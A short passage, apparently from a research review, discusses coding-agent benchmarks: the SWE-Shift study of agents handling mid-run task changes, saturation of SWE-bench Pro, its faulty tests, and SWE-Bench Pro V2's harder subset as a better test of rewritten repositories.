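None of these four studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026. *SWE-Shift* (2026) did test 17 systems as coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that agents often failed when the task or the project changed partway through a run. But those changes required a response from the agents, so failing to handle them is different from being misled by a rewrite that doesn't change the program's behavior.

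Older benchmarks are also becoming too easy to reveal small drops in the best agents' performance. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, the success rate of frontier models on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The benchmark also had faulty tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, and frontier systems now solve almost all of the remaining ones. Faulty tests may have added noise to the Pro results in *A Jagged Frontier*, but the original and rewritten projects used the same tests. The revised benchmark has a harder subset that still distinguishes between the strongest systems, so rewriting the repositories in that subset would be a more informative test of a model like GPT-6 Astra.
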